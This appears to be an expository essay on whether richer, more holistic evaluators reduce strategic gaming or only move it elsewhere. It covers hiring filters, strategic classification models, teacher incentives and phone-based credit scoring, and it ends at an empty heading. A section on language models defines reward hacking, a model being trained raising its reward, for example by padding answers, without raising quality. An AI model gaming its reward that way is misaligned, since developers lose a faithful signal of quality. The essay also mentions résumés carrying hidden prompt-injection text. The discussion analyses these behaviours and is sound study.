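# Do more holistic evaluators reduce strategic gaming or move it elsewhere?

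## Evaluators, gaming and what "holistic" can mean

Banks score borrowers, search engines score web pages, employers score applicants, and language model companies score their models' answers during training. An evaluator here means any person, formula or model that scores people or outputs and attaches a reward to the score. Anyone who wants the reward has a reason to look better than they are. A common remedy is to replace an evaluator that relies on a few fixed measures with a more holistic one, which uses more signals, interprets them together or in context, or exercises judgement. This may leave less room for faking, but it may also just change what people fake.

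Suppose someone applies for a job as a data analyst, and her résumé first goes through a keyword filter. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (Fofanah, 2026) describes such a filter as a simple rule that counts how many of the advertisement's required words occur in the résumé and passes it on if the count reaches a threshold. Those words are the filter's signals, where a signal is any observable feature that an evaluator uses. Her résumé is two words short. She can spend a month learning the two tools those words name and then list them, or she can type the words into her skills line tonight. Her score rises by the same amount either way. Learning the tools is improvement, because it raises her score by raising the quality the employer cares about, while typing the words is gaming, because it raises her score without changing that quality.

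Now a recruiter reads the whole application. The names of two tools count for little if nothing in the applicant's work history supports them, so tonight's edit no longer helps her. Inventing a project that uses both tools might help. If she does that, her gaming has moved from one signal to another (relocation), and faking takes an evening instead of a minute.

Early hiring software looked for exact matches and scored a résumé by how often a term occurred, according to *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), while current systems can compare meanings. Some applicants have responded by going well beyond rewording their résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found text hidden from human readers in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés.

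A keyword filter can also misjudge applicants who don't try to game it. Fofanah ran 1,000 synthetic pairs of résumés and jobs through such a filter and through software that matches by meaning. The filter passed 45% of the qualified candidates, and matching by meaning passed 92%. Most of the filter's wrongful rejections happened because the résumé used a synonym ("data modeling" for "statistical analysis"), a spelled-out acronym or a different job title. Fofanah held applicants' behaviour fixed, so these figures compare the evaluators before anyone has reacted to them. A qualified applicant who pastes in the advertisement's phrase is gaming under a strict reading of the definition, since her skill has not changed, yet the filter judges her correctly only because she did it.

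### Goodhart's law and the game of strategic classification

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The most commonly quoted wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

Gaming is only one way a measure can diverge from its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four. First, selecting on an imperfect measure selects for its errors along with the quality it is meant to measure. Second, extreme scores can lie in a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Third, the evaluator's own intervention can break that relationship. Fourth, other people pursuing their own goals can break it, and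 this adversarial variety is the closest to gaming. No choice of measure eliminates selection for error, so the top-scoring applicants will on average be somewhat worse than their scores indicate, even if all of them are honest.

The resulting damage varies a good deal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models a score as quality plus error and examines how expected quality changes as the cut-off rises. If quality and error follow independent bell curves and quality has three times the variance of error, people above a very high cut-off have an expected quality of about three quarters of that cut-off. The score hardly tracks differences in quality within this small group, but raising the cut-off still finds better people, so the failure is benign. The strong failure arises in the paper's other example, where enormous errors are far more common than enormous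 talent and go together with low quality. Raising the cut-off then drives expected quality towards its minimum. The model does not include deliberate gaming, but easy gaming could plausibly produce errors of this kind, since weak applicants have the most to gain from it.

Computer scientists use a game called strategic classification to model people who do act on purpose. In the version in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a player named Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting. A player named Contestant sees the rule and may change their features, at a known cost, before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change whenever it turns a rejection into an acceptance for a cost below 2. Jury tries to pick the rule that will be most accurate after Contestant responds.

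Their example is a school that finds that the number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do. Parents can game this by buying books nobody reads. To use invented numbers, say the school wants the children of families with 50 or more books, each book costs 0.04, and a family will spend anything less than 2 to get in. If the school sets its cut-off at 50, every family with at least one book will get in, buying more if it needs to. If the cut-off is 99, a family with 50 books will buy the 49 more it needs for 1.96, but a family with 49 books won't buy 50 more, because they would cost 2. The school then admits exactly the children it wants, but families with 50 to 98 books have to buy unread books to get a place they already deserved.

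Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule for costs like these, where each state has a fixed cost however one reaches it. The problem is computationally hard for arbitrary costs. They tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were only roughly correct.

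The game has an important limitation for holistic evaluators. It checks Jury's verdict against Contestant's original features, so accepting a child who became better prepared because the family bought and read the books would still count as a mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object to treating every response as gaming. A candidate can prepare for an interview by learning material that will help in the job or by memorising answers found online, and an employer would like a test that favours the learning. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction for loan applicants, who can shift spending between credit cards or take a money-management course. In the paper's linear model, problems arise when the signal that raises the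 score most for a given effort is one that people can improve without becoming better borrowers.

In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the cut-off choose easy manipulation that may fail over harder improvement that is certain to work. Moving the cut-off changes which people do this but not the overall pattern, which depends on how hard manipulation and improvement are and how well each works. If that is right, a richer evaluator has to change those factors to do any good, and making the same test stricter will not be enough.

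### Five ways to make an evaluator richer

"Holistic" covers at least five different changes, and there is little reason to expect them to act alike.

The plainest meaning of "holistic" is that the evaluator uses more signals. The employer's software might count years of experience and referrals as well as keywords. If points from a referral can make up for missing keywords, and referrals are easy to get, the employer has only added another thing to fake. If the software requires both, an applicant who has neither must fake both. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a case where a second signal helps for another reason. A restaurant on a review site can raise its ratings by paying for good reviews, or its visit count by paying people to check in, but better food raises both.

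Signals can also interact. A rule might credit a keyword only if a dated job in the work history would have required that skill. Adding the keyword alone then doesn't help, so an applicant trying to game the rule has to alter two entries and make them agree. A real drawback of such rules is that self-taught applicants also lose credit for their skills.

Reading content in context can mean anything from software that matches meanings to an expert's close reading. Fofanah's matcher turns the advertisement and the résumé into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and passes the résumé if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. It can recognise synonyms but cannot verify that the applicant did the work, and a résumé that copies the advertisement is certain to get the maximum score. An expert who checks whether the described projects fit together coherently sets a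 much harder test, though it is still partly a test of writing.

A manager with discretion may set the rule aside. Applicants then have no fixed weights to aim at, and the manager can ask a follow-up question that no one prepared for. But the manager can also like someone for bad reasons, so applicants can try to influence the manager's judgement.

The last change is to use several judges, and its effect depends heavily on whether they make the same mistakes. If an invented project fools each of three judges 30% of the time, independently, it fools a majority about 22% of the time. If the same projects fool all three, the figure stays at 30%. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* describes a résumé reviewer with separate language-model agents for areas such as skills, work experience and education. This gives each agent a narrower job, but agents built on one model may well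 share its weaknesses. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several measures could be key to mitigating Goodhart's law, but leave the problem for future work.

### What would count as an answer

Three quantities are worth measuring, and they can disagree.

One measure is how much accuracy the evaluator loses once people have a reason to game it. This is how often it is right when nobody is reacting to it, minus how often it is right after people have reacted. The second figure should use people's quality after they have reacted, so that real improvement doesn't count as an evaluator error.

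Another is the effort that people spend. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define a close relative, the social burden, as the average over qualified people of the least each would have to pay to be accepted. In symbols, with $c(x,x')$ the cost of moving from features $x$ to $x'$, $f$ the rule and $y=1$ for a qualified person:

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\middle|\; y=1\right]$$

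In the school example, this burden is what deserving families pay for unread books. Milli and colleagues prove that an evaluator increases the burden when it raises its accuracy in the face of gaming above what the ordinary best cut-off, the one that ignores gaming, allows. They assume that looking more qualified always costs more and that looking less qualified is free. Any rule then amounts to a cut-off on how likely a person is to be qualified, and the evaluator can gain that accuracy only by raising the cut-off. But the theorem takes the costs as given, so it does not rule out a new signal that is expensive to fake and free for the qualified.

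The last quantity is which signals people put their effort into and how much of that effort goes into improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan call a person's division of effort among activities an effort profile. This is the hardest of the three quantities to observe, because the evaluator sees only the signals that the effort produces.

A hypothetical example shows why accuracy alone is not enough to judge an evaluator. Of 100 applicants, half are qualified, and the keyword filter and a reader of whole applications each judge 90 correctly when nobody games. Then 30 unqualified applicants, whom both would have rejected, start gaming. Against the filter, each spends ten minutes adding keywords, and all 30 get through. Against the reader, each spends three hours making up a project, and ten get through.

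| | Keyword filter | Reader of the whole application |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions before gaming | 90 | 90 |
| Correct decisions after gaming | 60 | 80 |
| Hours spent on keywords | 5 | 0 |
| Hours spent on invented projects | 0 | 90 |
| Hours spent on learning | 0 | 0 |

Measured by lost accuracy, the reader has cut gaming by two thirds, from 30 points to 10. But the applicants now spend eighteen times as long on it, and they have switched entirely from one kind of fakery to another. Suppose instead that the 30 had spent those 90 hours studying, and that ten of them became qualified and got through. If decisions are scored against the applicants' original quality, as in Hardt and colleagues' game, the reader would again be right 80 times out of 100, the same as with the invented projects. Telling the two outcomes apart would require a record of how the applicants spent the hours or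 a new assessment of their skills.

A holistic evaluator reduces gaming in the full sense if people put less total effort into faking once they have had time to adapt, and the evaluator's accuracy holds up. If they put less effort into faking the old signal but more into faking another, the gaming has moved, even if accuracy has improved and an employer might welcome the change.

### Language models as evaluators and as the evaluated

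A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text that can follow instructions written in ordinary language. An LLM grader, or judge, is an LLM used to score or compare texts. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), for example, an LLM receives sample résumés, a description of the career adviser it should act as, and criteria for a good résumé, and then assesses new résumés. LLM graders can come close to human ones on ordinary material. In *Agentic Knowledge Tracing* (2026), three experts and an LLM rated the same events from a financial-literacy game on a four-point rubric. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.68, and adding the LLM as a fourth rater lowered this to 0.62. This result is encouraging about accuracy in the absence of gaming, but it is little evidence of how LLM graders handle texts written to sway them.

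A reward model is a model whose score developers use as the reward when training another model. Developers commonly build one by having people compare pairs of answers to the same question, then training the reward model so that preferred answers tend to get higher scores. The usual formula converts the gap between two scores into a probability, so a gap of 2 means a predicted 88% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and it can pick up the wrong cues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that if longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, a reward model may come to use length itself as a signal, and that selecting for its score will then produce longer answers that are no better.

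The model being trained, called the policy, assigns probabilities to possible answers to a question and produces one. In strategic classification terms, the policy has Contestant's role and the reward model applies Jury's rule, except that the policy pays no money and need not intend to deceive. Padding an answer carries almost no penalty unless the developers add one.

Reinforcement learning connects the policy and the evaluator. The policy writes several answers to a question, the evaluator scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle then repeats with new questions. Reward hacking, which is gaming by a policy, occurs when the reward rises but the quality the developers wanted does not. A job applicant might learn something from a dozen rejections, most of them without reasons, while a training run can collect scores on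 millions of answers, and each score can change what the policy writes next.

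## How people divide their effort when more is scored

To see how adding signals changes what people fake, suppose an evaluator scores each person with a weighted sum of signals, $\sum_k w_k x_k$, where $x_k$ is the value of signal $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Someone can raise signal $k$ by an amount $a_k$ without improving, which takes effort $c_k a_k^2/2$. Because the amount is squared, each further bit of faking takes more effort than the one before. For example, the tenth invented detail on a résumé is harder to add than the first because it has to agree with the other nine. A signal with a larger $c_k$ is harder to fake.

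If a point of score is worth one unit to the person, they choose the amounts that maximise

$$\sum_k w_k a_k-\sum_k \tfrac{1}{2}c_k a_k^2 .$$

Faking a little more on signal $k$ gains $w_k$ per unit and costs $c_k a_k$ per unit, so the person stops where the two are equal, at $a_k=w_k/c_k$. Their score has then risen by

$$\sum_k w_k a_k=\sum_k \frac{w_k^2}{c_k}.$$

This rise is the score's inflation, and the cost of faking equals half of it. The weight is squared because a heavier weight both makes people fake more and makes each unit of faking add more to the score. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) uses the same cost function to study predictive scores such as the US FICO credit score.

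If an evaluator uses one signal, with a weight of 1 and a faking difficulty of 1, people fake one unit and inflation is 1. If the evaluator then adds two signals, one four times as hard to fake as the original and one a quarter as hard, and gives all three a weight of one third, inflation falls to 0.58. People fake the original signal only a third as much as before, but they fake the easy one by 1.33 units, which is more than they faked the original when it was the only signal. The easy signal accounts for 76% of the remaining inflation.

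Equal weights happened to give a favorable result. An evaluator that fits its weights to data from before anyone reacted to the scoring may put the most weight on the easy signal, because those data don't show how easy it is to fake. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, where the easy signal gets 0.6, inflation is 1.49, about 50% higher than with one signal.

| Evaluator | Weights | Units faked on each signal | Inflation |
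|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Three signals, equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.08, 1.33 | 0.58 |
| Three signals, most weight on the easy one | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.20, 0.05, 2.40 | 1.49 |
| Three signals, weights in proportion to cost | 0.19, 0.76, 0.05 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Three signals, equal weights, one tool for all | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |

When the weights add up to 1, inflation is lowest if each weight is proportional to the difficulty of faking that signal. This minimum equals one divided by the sum of the difficulties, so adding a signal lowers it a little, even if that signal is easy to fake. An evaluator would seldom want exactly these weights, because they don't reflect how well each signal predicts quality. The evaluator would also need to know the difficulties. The values here are invented, but researchers have estimated such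 values in a field experiment.

The last row of the table drops the assumption that people have to fake each signal separately. Suppose a program that writes entire applications raises all three signals together, with the effort it used to take to fake the first one alone. Each unit of effort with the program adds a third of a point through each signal, or one point in total, so people use one unit and inflation returns to 1. If they can also keep faking each signal by hand, with that effort counted separately, inflation reaches 1.58. The evaluator's protection depends on how many separate things a faker has to do, which can be far fewer than the number of signals.

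The benefit of spreading weight across signals also depends on each extra unit costing more than the last. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes a fixed price per unit and a fixed budget, so a person spends the whole budget on the signal with the highest ratio of weight to price. If 1, 4 and 0.25 are treated as prices and everyone has a budget of 1, people gain 1 point with the single signal. With three equal weights, they spend everything on the easy signal, raise it by four units and gain 1.33 points. Moving from one signal to three equal weights, which cut inflation by 42% under rising costs, therefore raises it by a third under fixed prices. Fake reviews bought at a set price each seem closer to the fixed-price case, and an invented career seems closer to the rising-cost case.

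### Why unequal ability to game does the damage

Inflation does not necessarily make an evaluator less accurate. In the model, it depends on the weights and on how hard each signal is to fake, but not on quality. If faking is equally hard for everyone, all scores rise by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. An evaluator that knows the amount can subtract it. Ball proves more generally that gaming destroys no information if $\sum_k w_k^2/c_k$ is the same for everybody, where the $w_k$ are the weights that would be best if nobody faked and $c_k$ is how hard signal $k$ is for a given person to fake. This holds even if people reach that sum by faking different signals. The faking is still wasteful. In the one-signal example, each person spends half a unit on it and keeps the same rank.

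This reasoning applies to a sliding score. Under a pass mark, only people who are below it but close enough to reach it have a reason to fake, so people who find faking equally hard fake different amounts. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* works out the levels at which people under such a rule begin to act at all, switch between manipulation and improvement, and start to gamble on manipulation.

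A more serious problem is that faking is harder for some people than for others. Suppose Ana's honest score is 5.0 and Ben's is 5.5, on one signal with a weight of 1. The difficulty of faking is 0.5 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Ana inflates her score by 2 to reach 7.0, and Ben inflates his by 1 to reach 6.5, so the evaluator wrongly ranks Ana above Ben. Subtracting the average inflation doesn't help, because a score of 7.0 could come from a strong applicant who fakes a little or a weaker one who fakes a lot.

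Faking may be easier for people with more money, better advice or fewer scruples. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) models differences in scruples. Everyone has the same reward and the same basic difficulty in manipulating their score, and each person's aversion to gaming multiplies that difficulty. The people most willing to game are therefore those with the lowest aversion. In the model above, someone with half the aversion would inflate their score twice as much. A shared basic difficulty is plausible for health insurance plans, for example, which would all have to report similar procedures to justify a false diagnosis.

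Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, examine what happens when gaming a score is harder for some social groups than for others. Their example is the SAT, an American college entrance test, where some families can pay for coaching that raises scores without better preparing students for college. The evaluator knows how hard gaming is for each group but has to use one rule for everybody. Hu and colleagues prove that the evaluator's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the group that can game the score more easily and wrongly rejects some members of the other group.

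When one group can raise its scores more easily than another, no single cut-off sorts everybody correctly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that students are qualified if their honest score is at least 60, and that to get accepted, richer students would find it worthwhile to add up to 20 points and poorer students up to 5. A cut-off of 80 would sort the richer group correctly but reject poorer students with honest scores from 60 to 74. A cut-off of 65 would sort the poorer group correctly but accept richer students with honest scores from 45 to 59. At 70, the college would make both mistakes. Moving the cut-off was enough for the school in Hardt and colleagues' example, where every family faced the same costs.

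Hu and colleagues find cases in which subsidising the poorer group's costs benefits only the evaluator and leaves both groups worse off. In the example, suppose the college had settled on a cut-off of 65 and then subsidised coaching so that poorer students could also afford 20 extra points. The college could then move the cut-off to 80 and make no mistakes, but no student would gain. A poorer student with an honest score of 65, who used to get in without coaching, would have to pay for 15 points. Richer students with 65 to 79 would have to pay too, and those with 45 to 59 would lose their places.

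A holistic evaluator may add a signal that only a few people can fake easily. Essays and unpaid internships are plausible examples. Average inflation could then fall while the ranking becomes less accurate.

But unequal costs can also help the evaluator. If Ben had been the one with a cost of 0.5, he would have finished on 7.5 and Ana on 6.0, and the gap between them would have grown from 0.5 to 1.5. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described the general case, in which better people find a signal easier to raise and so raise it further, which lets the evaluator infer their quality from it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point out that an evaluator in this position can match every reward to quality exactly, even though everyone is responding to the rule. A practical exercise that takes a competent analyst an evening and anyone else a week might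 come close to this.

Deserving people find gaming easier in some settings but not in others. Frankel and Kartik expect good schooling and access to test preparation to go together, since both depend on family background. They expect the opposite of online sellers, because a seller who pays for fake reviews may also skimp on the product.

### When one task takes effort from another

The cases so far have involved only faking, not improvement, and faking one signal hasn't made it harder to fake the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who must divide limited attention among several tasks. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills, and critics feared that a bonus would draw teachers away from encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. This problem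 differs from cheating because a teacher who replaces creative writing with drill is doing honest work that raises basic skills. Cheating also happens, and Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

Their model gives the best size for the bonus. Suppose the school can measure basic skills perfectly and higher-order skills not at all, and that teachers put some effort into both without extra pay. The best bonus per unit of effort on basic skills is

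$$B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on basic and on higher-order skills. The fraction comes from the teacher's costs and is the amount of higher-order teaching that each extra unit of drill displaces. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and an extra hour of drill displaces 0.6 of an hour of the other kind, the bonus should be 0.4. A school that ignored the displacement would set it at 1.

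Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. In an example from Holmstrom and Milgrom, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful the builder is, and a careless job is worthless to the homeowner. For a fixed wage, the builder will willingly work a certain number of hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time makes the builder put all the effort into speed, which makes the job worthless.

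Scoring more can help if the evaluator finds a usable measure of the neglected task, because it can then reward both tasks and no longer has to keep the reward for the first one low. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this argument to explain why commercial building contracts often include clauses on timely completion and home remodelling contracts seldom do. Commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can also specify and monitor quality. The argument holds only if the new measure responds to real work on the neglected task. If people can raise the measure without doing that work, scoring it gives them another unproductive way to spend their time.

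Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when a rule can get people to choose improvement over gaming. In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. Students split a fixed amount of time between studying, cheating on the test, and copying homework from the internet. An hour of study adds 2 to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. If only one mark counts, studying raises it less than gaming it does.

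The teacher can still make study the best choice. If marks rise in proportion to effort and each piece counts for half of the grade, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for more than two thirds, cheating on it is the best choice again. So an evaluator that adds a second signal can make real work the best choice even when both signals are easier to fake than to earn, as long as real work raises both and each kind of faking raises only one.

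In general, whether a scoring rule can get students to study depends on whether cheating and copying would earn them the same marks in less time. Suppose a student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying to match the marks from an hour of study. That takes 80 minutes, so studying is faster. If an hour of study added only 1 to each mark, 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying would match it and leave 20 minutes to spare. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in this second case students will not study at all under any rule that never penalises a higher mark. When study is the faster way to earn both marks, some set of weights will get students to study, but the right weights depend on how much time students have and how quickly the returns to effort diminish.

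This condition fails when a tool can fake everything at once. If an hour with a chatbot added 3 to both marks, 40 minutes with it would raise them as much as an hour of study, and reweighting the two marks could not make study the better use of time. The teacher would need a signal that the chatbot does not raise.

According to another of their theorems, if any rule that never penalises a higher signal can produce a given division of effort, then a weighted sum can produce it too. Making such a rule more complicated, for example by letting signals interact, therefore does not widen the range of behaviour an evaluator can induce. The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into signals, and it leaves open whether a complicated rule would judge people more accurately. It also does not cover rules that treat a good signal as suspicious, as when a teacher marks a student down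 because perfect homework came with a failed test. Most experienced human evaluators probably do something similar.

Later work changes the setting or the goal. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to pass-or-fail rules and to people who only partly understand the rule or how their own signals affect one another. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* studies which rule would raise quality most across a population when the evaluator sees only some features. With linear scores, the best rule is a projection of the true quality score, which roughly means it keeps as much of that score as the visible features can express.

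Bechavod and colleagues show how an evaluator that may not know which signals reflect real work could find out from people's reactions. In their example, students with good school grades have done well at university in the past, and so have students whose parents arrived at the open day in an expensive car. If the university gives weight to cars, families will rent them. Cars then stop predicting success, and the university will reduce their weight the next time it refits its formula. If it gives weight to grades and students study harder, they do better at university and grades keep their weight. Bechavod and colleagues prove that repeated refitting recovers the true weights, given enough people and a suitable way of choosing between formulas that fit equally well. But this works only if the changes are real. If students cheat to raise their grades, they learn nothing, and refitting the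 formula to those grades would reveal little about whether learning matters.

### Giving less weight to data that people can manipulate

Refitting has a weakness when people differ in how well they game. Frankel and Kartik analyse this with one signal per person, $x=\eta+m\beta\gamma$, where $\eta$ is the honest value the evaluator wants to know, $\gamma$ is the person's gaming ability, $m$ is how easily people in general can manipulate the signal, and $\beta$ is the weight on the signal. This is the earlier model with $1/c$ split into a personal part, $\gamma$, and a common part, $m$.

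In their worked example, honest values and gaming ability vary equally and independently, each with a variance of 1, and $m$ is 1. If the evaluator corrects for average inflation, its expected squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2+\beta^4 .$$

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between people. The second is the error from unequal gaming, which grows very fast as the weight increases. An evaluator that expects no gaming sets the weight at 1. Its error is then 1, the same as if it had ignored the signal and treated everyone as average.

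When the evaluator refits its rule to the manipulated data, the best-fitting weight is 0.5. People then game less, the signal becomes more reliable, and the next two fits give 0.8 and 0.61. The weight keeps swinging back and forth until it settles at about 0.68, where refitting no longer changes it. The error there is 0.32, but a weight of about 0.59 would reduce it to 0.29.

Refitting misses this better weight because it takes people's behaviour as given. The weight of 0.68 fits the existing data best, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm to the fit, and the resulting reduction in gaming outweighs that harm. The example of Ana and Ben shows the same effect. Ana overtakes Ben when the reward per unit of signal is 1, but he stays ahead when it is below 0.5, because lowering the reward shrinks her advantage in faking faster than it shrinks the honest difference between them.

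Keeping the weight at 0.59 takes discipline, because the evaluator will see in its own data that 0.74 would fit better. A dominant search engine could hold to the lower figure. A bank competing with many others may be unable to, since its choice hardly affects how borrowers behave and underusing the data only puts it at a disadvantage. Frankel and Kartik also assume that the evaluator cares only about the honest value. Their advice to keep the weight low can reverse if the evaluator cares enough about whatever makes people good at raising the signal. For example, a college might reasonably value the ability to prepare for a test.

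Ball extends the analysis to several signals and puts a scoring company between the person and the decision-maker. FICO, for example, sees a borrower's features and sends a lender one number, which the lender takes as its best estimate and acts on. Ball finds that the most accurate score gives some signals less weight than a lender who saw them all would, which discourages faking, and gives other signals more. The extra weight is necessary because the score has to be right on average. If the company shrank every weight, the lender would notice that scores understated the differences between borrowers and would scale the scores back up.

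Having less information helps the lender here. If it saw every feature, it would make full use of the manipulated ones, and borrowers would know it. Seeing only a single score prevents this. The lender would do better still if it could commit to its decisions in advance. Ball shows that, when errors on different signals are unrelated, every weight would then be smaller than in the company's score.

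In that same case, a signal loses more weight if people differ more in their ability to fake it, or if its honest value is more informative. So the earlier table is an incomplete guide to which signals an evaluator should distrust. If everyone can fake a signal easily and equally, faking adds the same amount to every score. A signal that is hard for most people to fake but easy for a few can do far more harm, and the average difficulty of faking it would not reveal this. Ball also proves that when people differ in how well they can fake every signal, a lender that sees all the features becomes less accurate as the stakes rise, so the same signals may work well for a small loan and badly for a mortgage.

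### More flexible rules and who moves first

Evaluators can use rules more complex than weighted sums. A neural network, for example, can fit curves, thresholds and interactions between signals. In machine learning, the set of rules an evaluator may choose from is its model class, and one class is more expressive than another if it contains all of the other's rules and more. When nobody reacts to the rule and data are unlimited, a more expressive class can never do worse, because the evaluator can always pick the rule it would have used before. In *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, Handina and Mazumdar (2024) show that a more expressive class can do worse when people react, even with infinite data, so overfitting cannot be the cause.

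Having a larger class of rules to choose from can't leave an evaluator worse off if it moves first, publishing a rule and sticking to it. The evaluator could commit to the old rule and get the old response, so it will choose a new one only if the result is better. The school in Hardt and colleagues' game is in this position, as is a bank that publishes a fixed formula. The guarantee disappears if people move first and the evaluator fits its rule to what they have done, or if both sides settle into a pattern in which each responds to the other. A manager who judges each case as it comes, or a bank that refits its model to every month's applications, is closer to one of these two situations.

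In one of their examples, people move before the evaluator does. The evaluator wants to predict an outcome that is a linear combination of people's true signals, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Predicting 0 for everyone would therefore give an average squared error of 1. Before the evaluator fits a rule, the whole population agrees to inflate its signals by the same amount, $k$, which can be as large as 10 without penalty. They know the evaluator will fit the best rule in its class to the inflated signals, and they choose $k$ to make the average prediction as high as possible.

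The smaller class contains only straight lines through zero. Inflation by $k$ shifts all the data in one direction, which flattens the best-fitting line to a slope of $1/(1+k^2)$. The average prediction is this slope times $k$. It is highest at $k=1$, where both the slope and the average prediction are 0.5. Beyond that point, the flatter slope lowers the average prediction more than the extra inflation raises it. The evaluator's error at $k=1$ is 0.5.

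The larger class adds a bump, which is an extra positive or negative amount for people whose reported signals are close to zero, and which fades quickly further out. People who report values near zero after inflating are really below average, so the evaluator fits a negative bump to lower their predictions. If people kept inflating by 1, the evaluator's error would drop to about 0.2. But the average prediction for these people would also drop to about 0.2, so they look for a better amount. With two signals, the best amount to inflate by is about 3.4. Few people then report anything near zero, so the bump affects few predictions. The fitted line is almost flat, and the evaluator's error is 0.78.

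The larger class fits better for any given amount of inflation. At an inflation of 3.4, the smaller class would have an error of 0.92. The larger class ends up worse because it leads people to inflate more. People also lose, since their average prediction is about 0.23 instead of 0.5.

The example is rather artificial, because neither class lets the evaluator add or subtract a constant. If it could, it would subtract the shared inflation and predict perfectly, since gaming is harmless when everyone does it in the same way. That kind of flexibility would have solved the evaluator's problem, even though the kind in the example makes it worse off. Moving first also requires people to coordinate, which separate job applicants could hardly do. Handina and Mazumdar connect this coordination with collective action by groups of users and with deliberate poisoning of training data.

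Their main theorem assumes that neither side leads, that losses are smooth and bowl-shaped, that people's behaviour shifts when the rule does, and that there is a single equilibrium, where each side is responding as well as it can to the other. If a different pair of choices by the two sides would make the evaluator better off without hurting the people it scores, then some smaller class of rules gives the evaluator a better equilibrium. This condition fails in pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Fraud detection may be close to pure conflict, so a more expressive class of rules should keep helping the evaluator there.

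Holistic evaluation can also lead some people to submit random data because they object to the evaluator using certain personal signals. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time without those signals. If using them makes 30% of the data random, it will be wrong on half of those cases, so its overall error rate will be at least 15% even if it makes no mistakes on the rest. It would make fewer errors by not using the signals, provided people can see that it doesn't use them.

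The theorem shows that a better, smaller class exists but gives little help in finding it, because the construction uses the other side's losses, which an evaluator may not know. Handina and Mazumdar suggest trying several classes in turn, letting people adapt to each, and dropping those that clearly do worse. They prove that this finds the best of these classes when both sides adjust gradually in a well-behaved game. The evaluator has to let people adapt before comparing classes, because until then the most expressive class will nearly always look best.

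## Credit scoring: what each signal costs to fake

The worked examples above used invented faking difficulties. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured real ones in Kenya, where many lenders offer small loans through phone apps. The apps run in the background and turn data on calls, texts, movements and app use into a credit score. Around the time of the study, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Some people had already learned to exploit the scores. One fraudster spent months generating phone histories on 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

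Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that recorded over 1,000 indicators of phone use. The study had 1,557 participants. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so the app paid participants according to what it predicted about them, such as their income. Payments averaged between three and four dollars a week, slightly less than a typical digital loan of $4.80, but participants didn't have to pay the money back.

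In some weeks participants earned the same whatever they did, so the researchers could record their normal behaviour. In others, the app offered each person a randomly chosen payment for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few offers deducted money instead. In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classified as, for example, a high earner. Making more phone calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so whatever people did to look like high earners was gaming. The experiment therefore isolates gaming, but it can't show whether a score could also encourage people to become better borrowers.

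### The price of a text message

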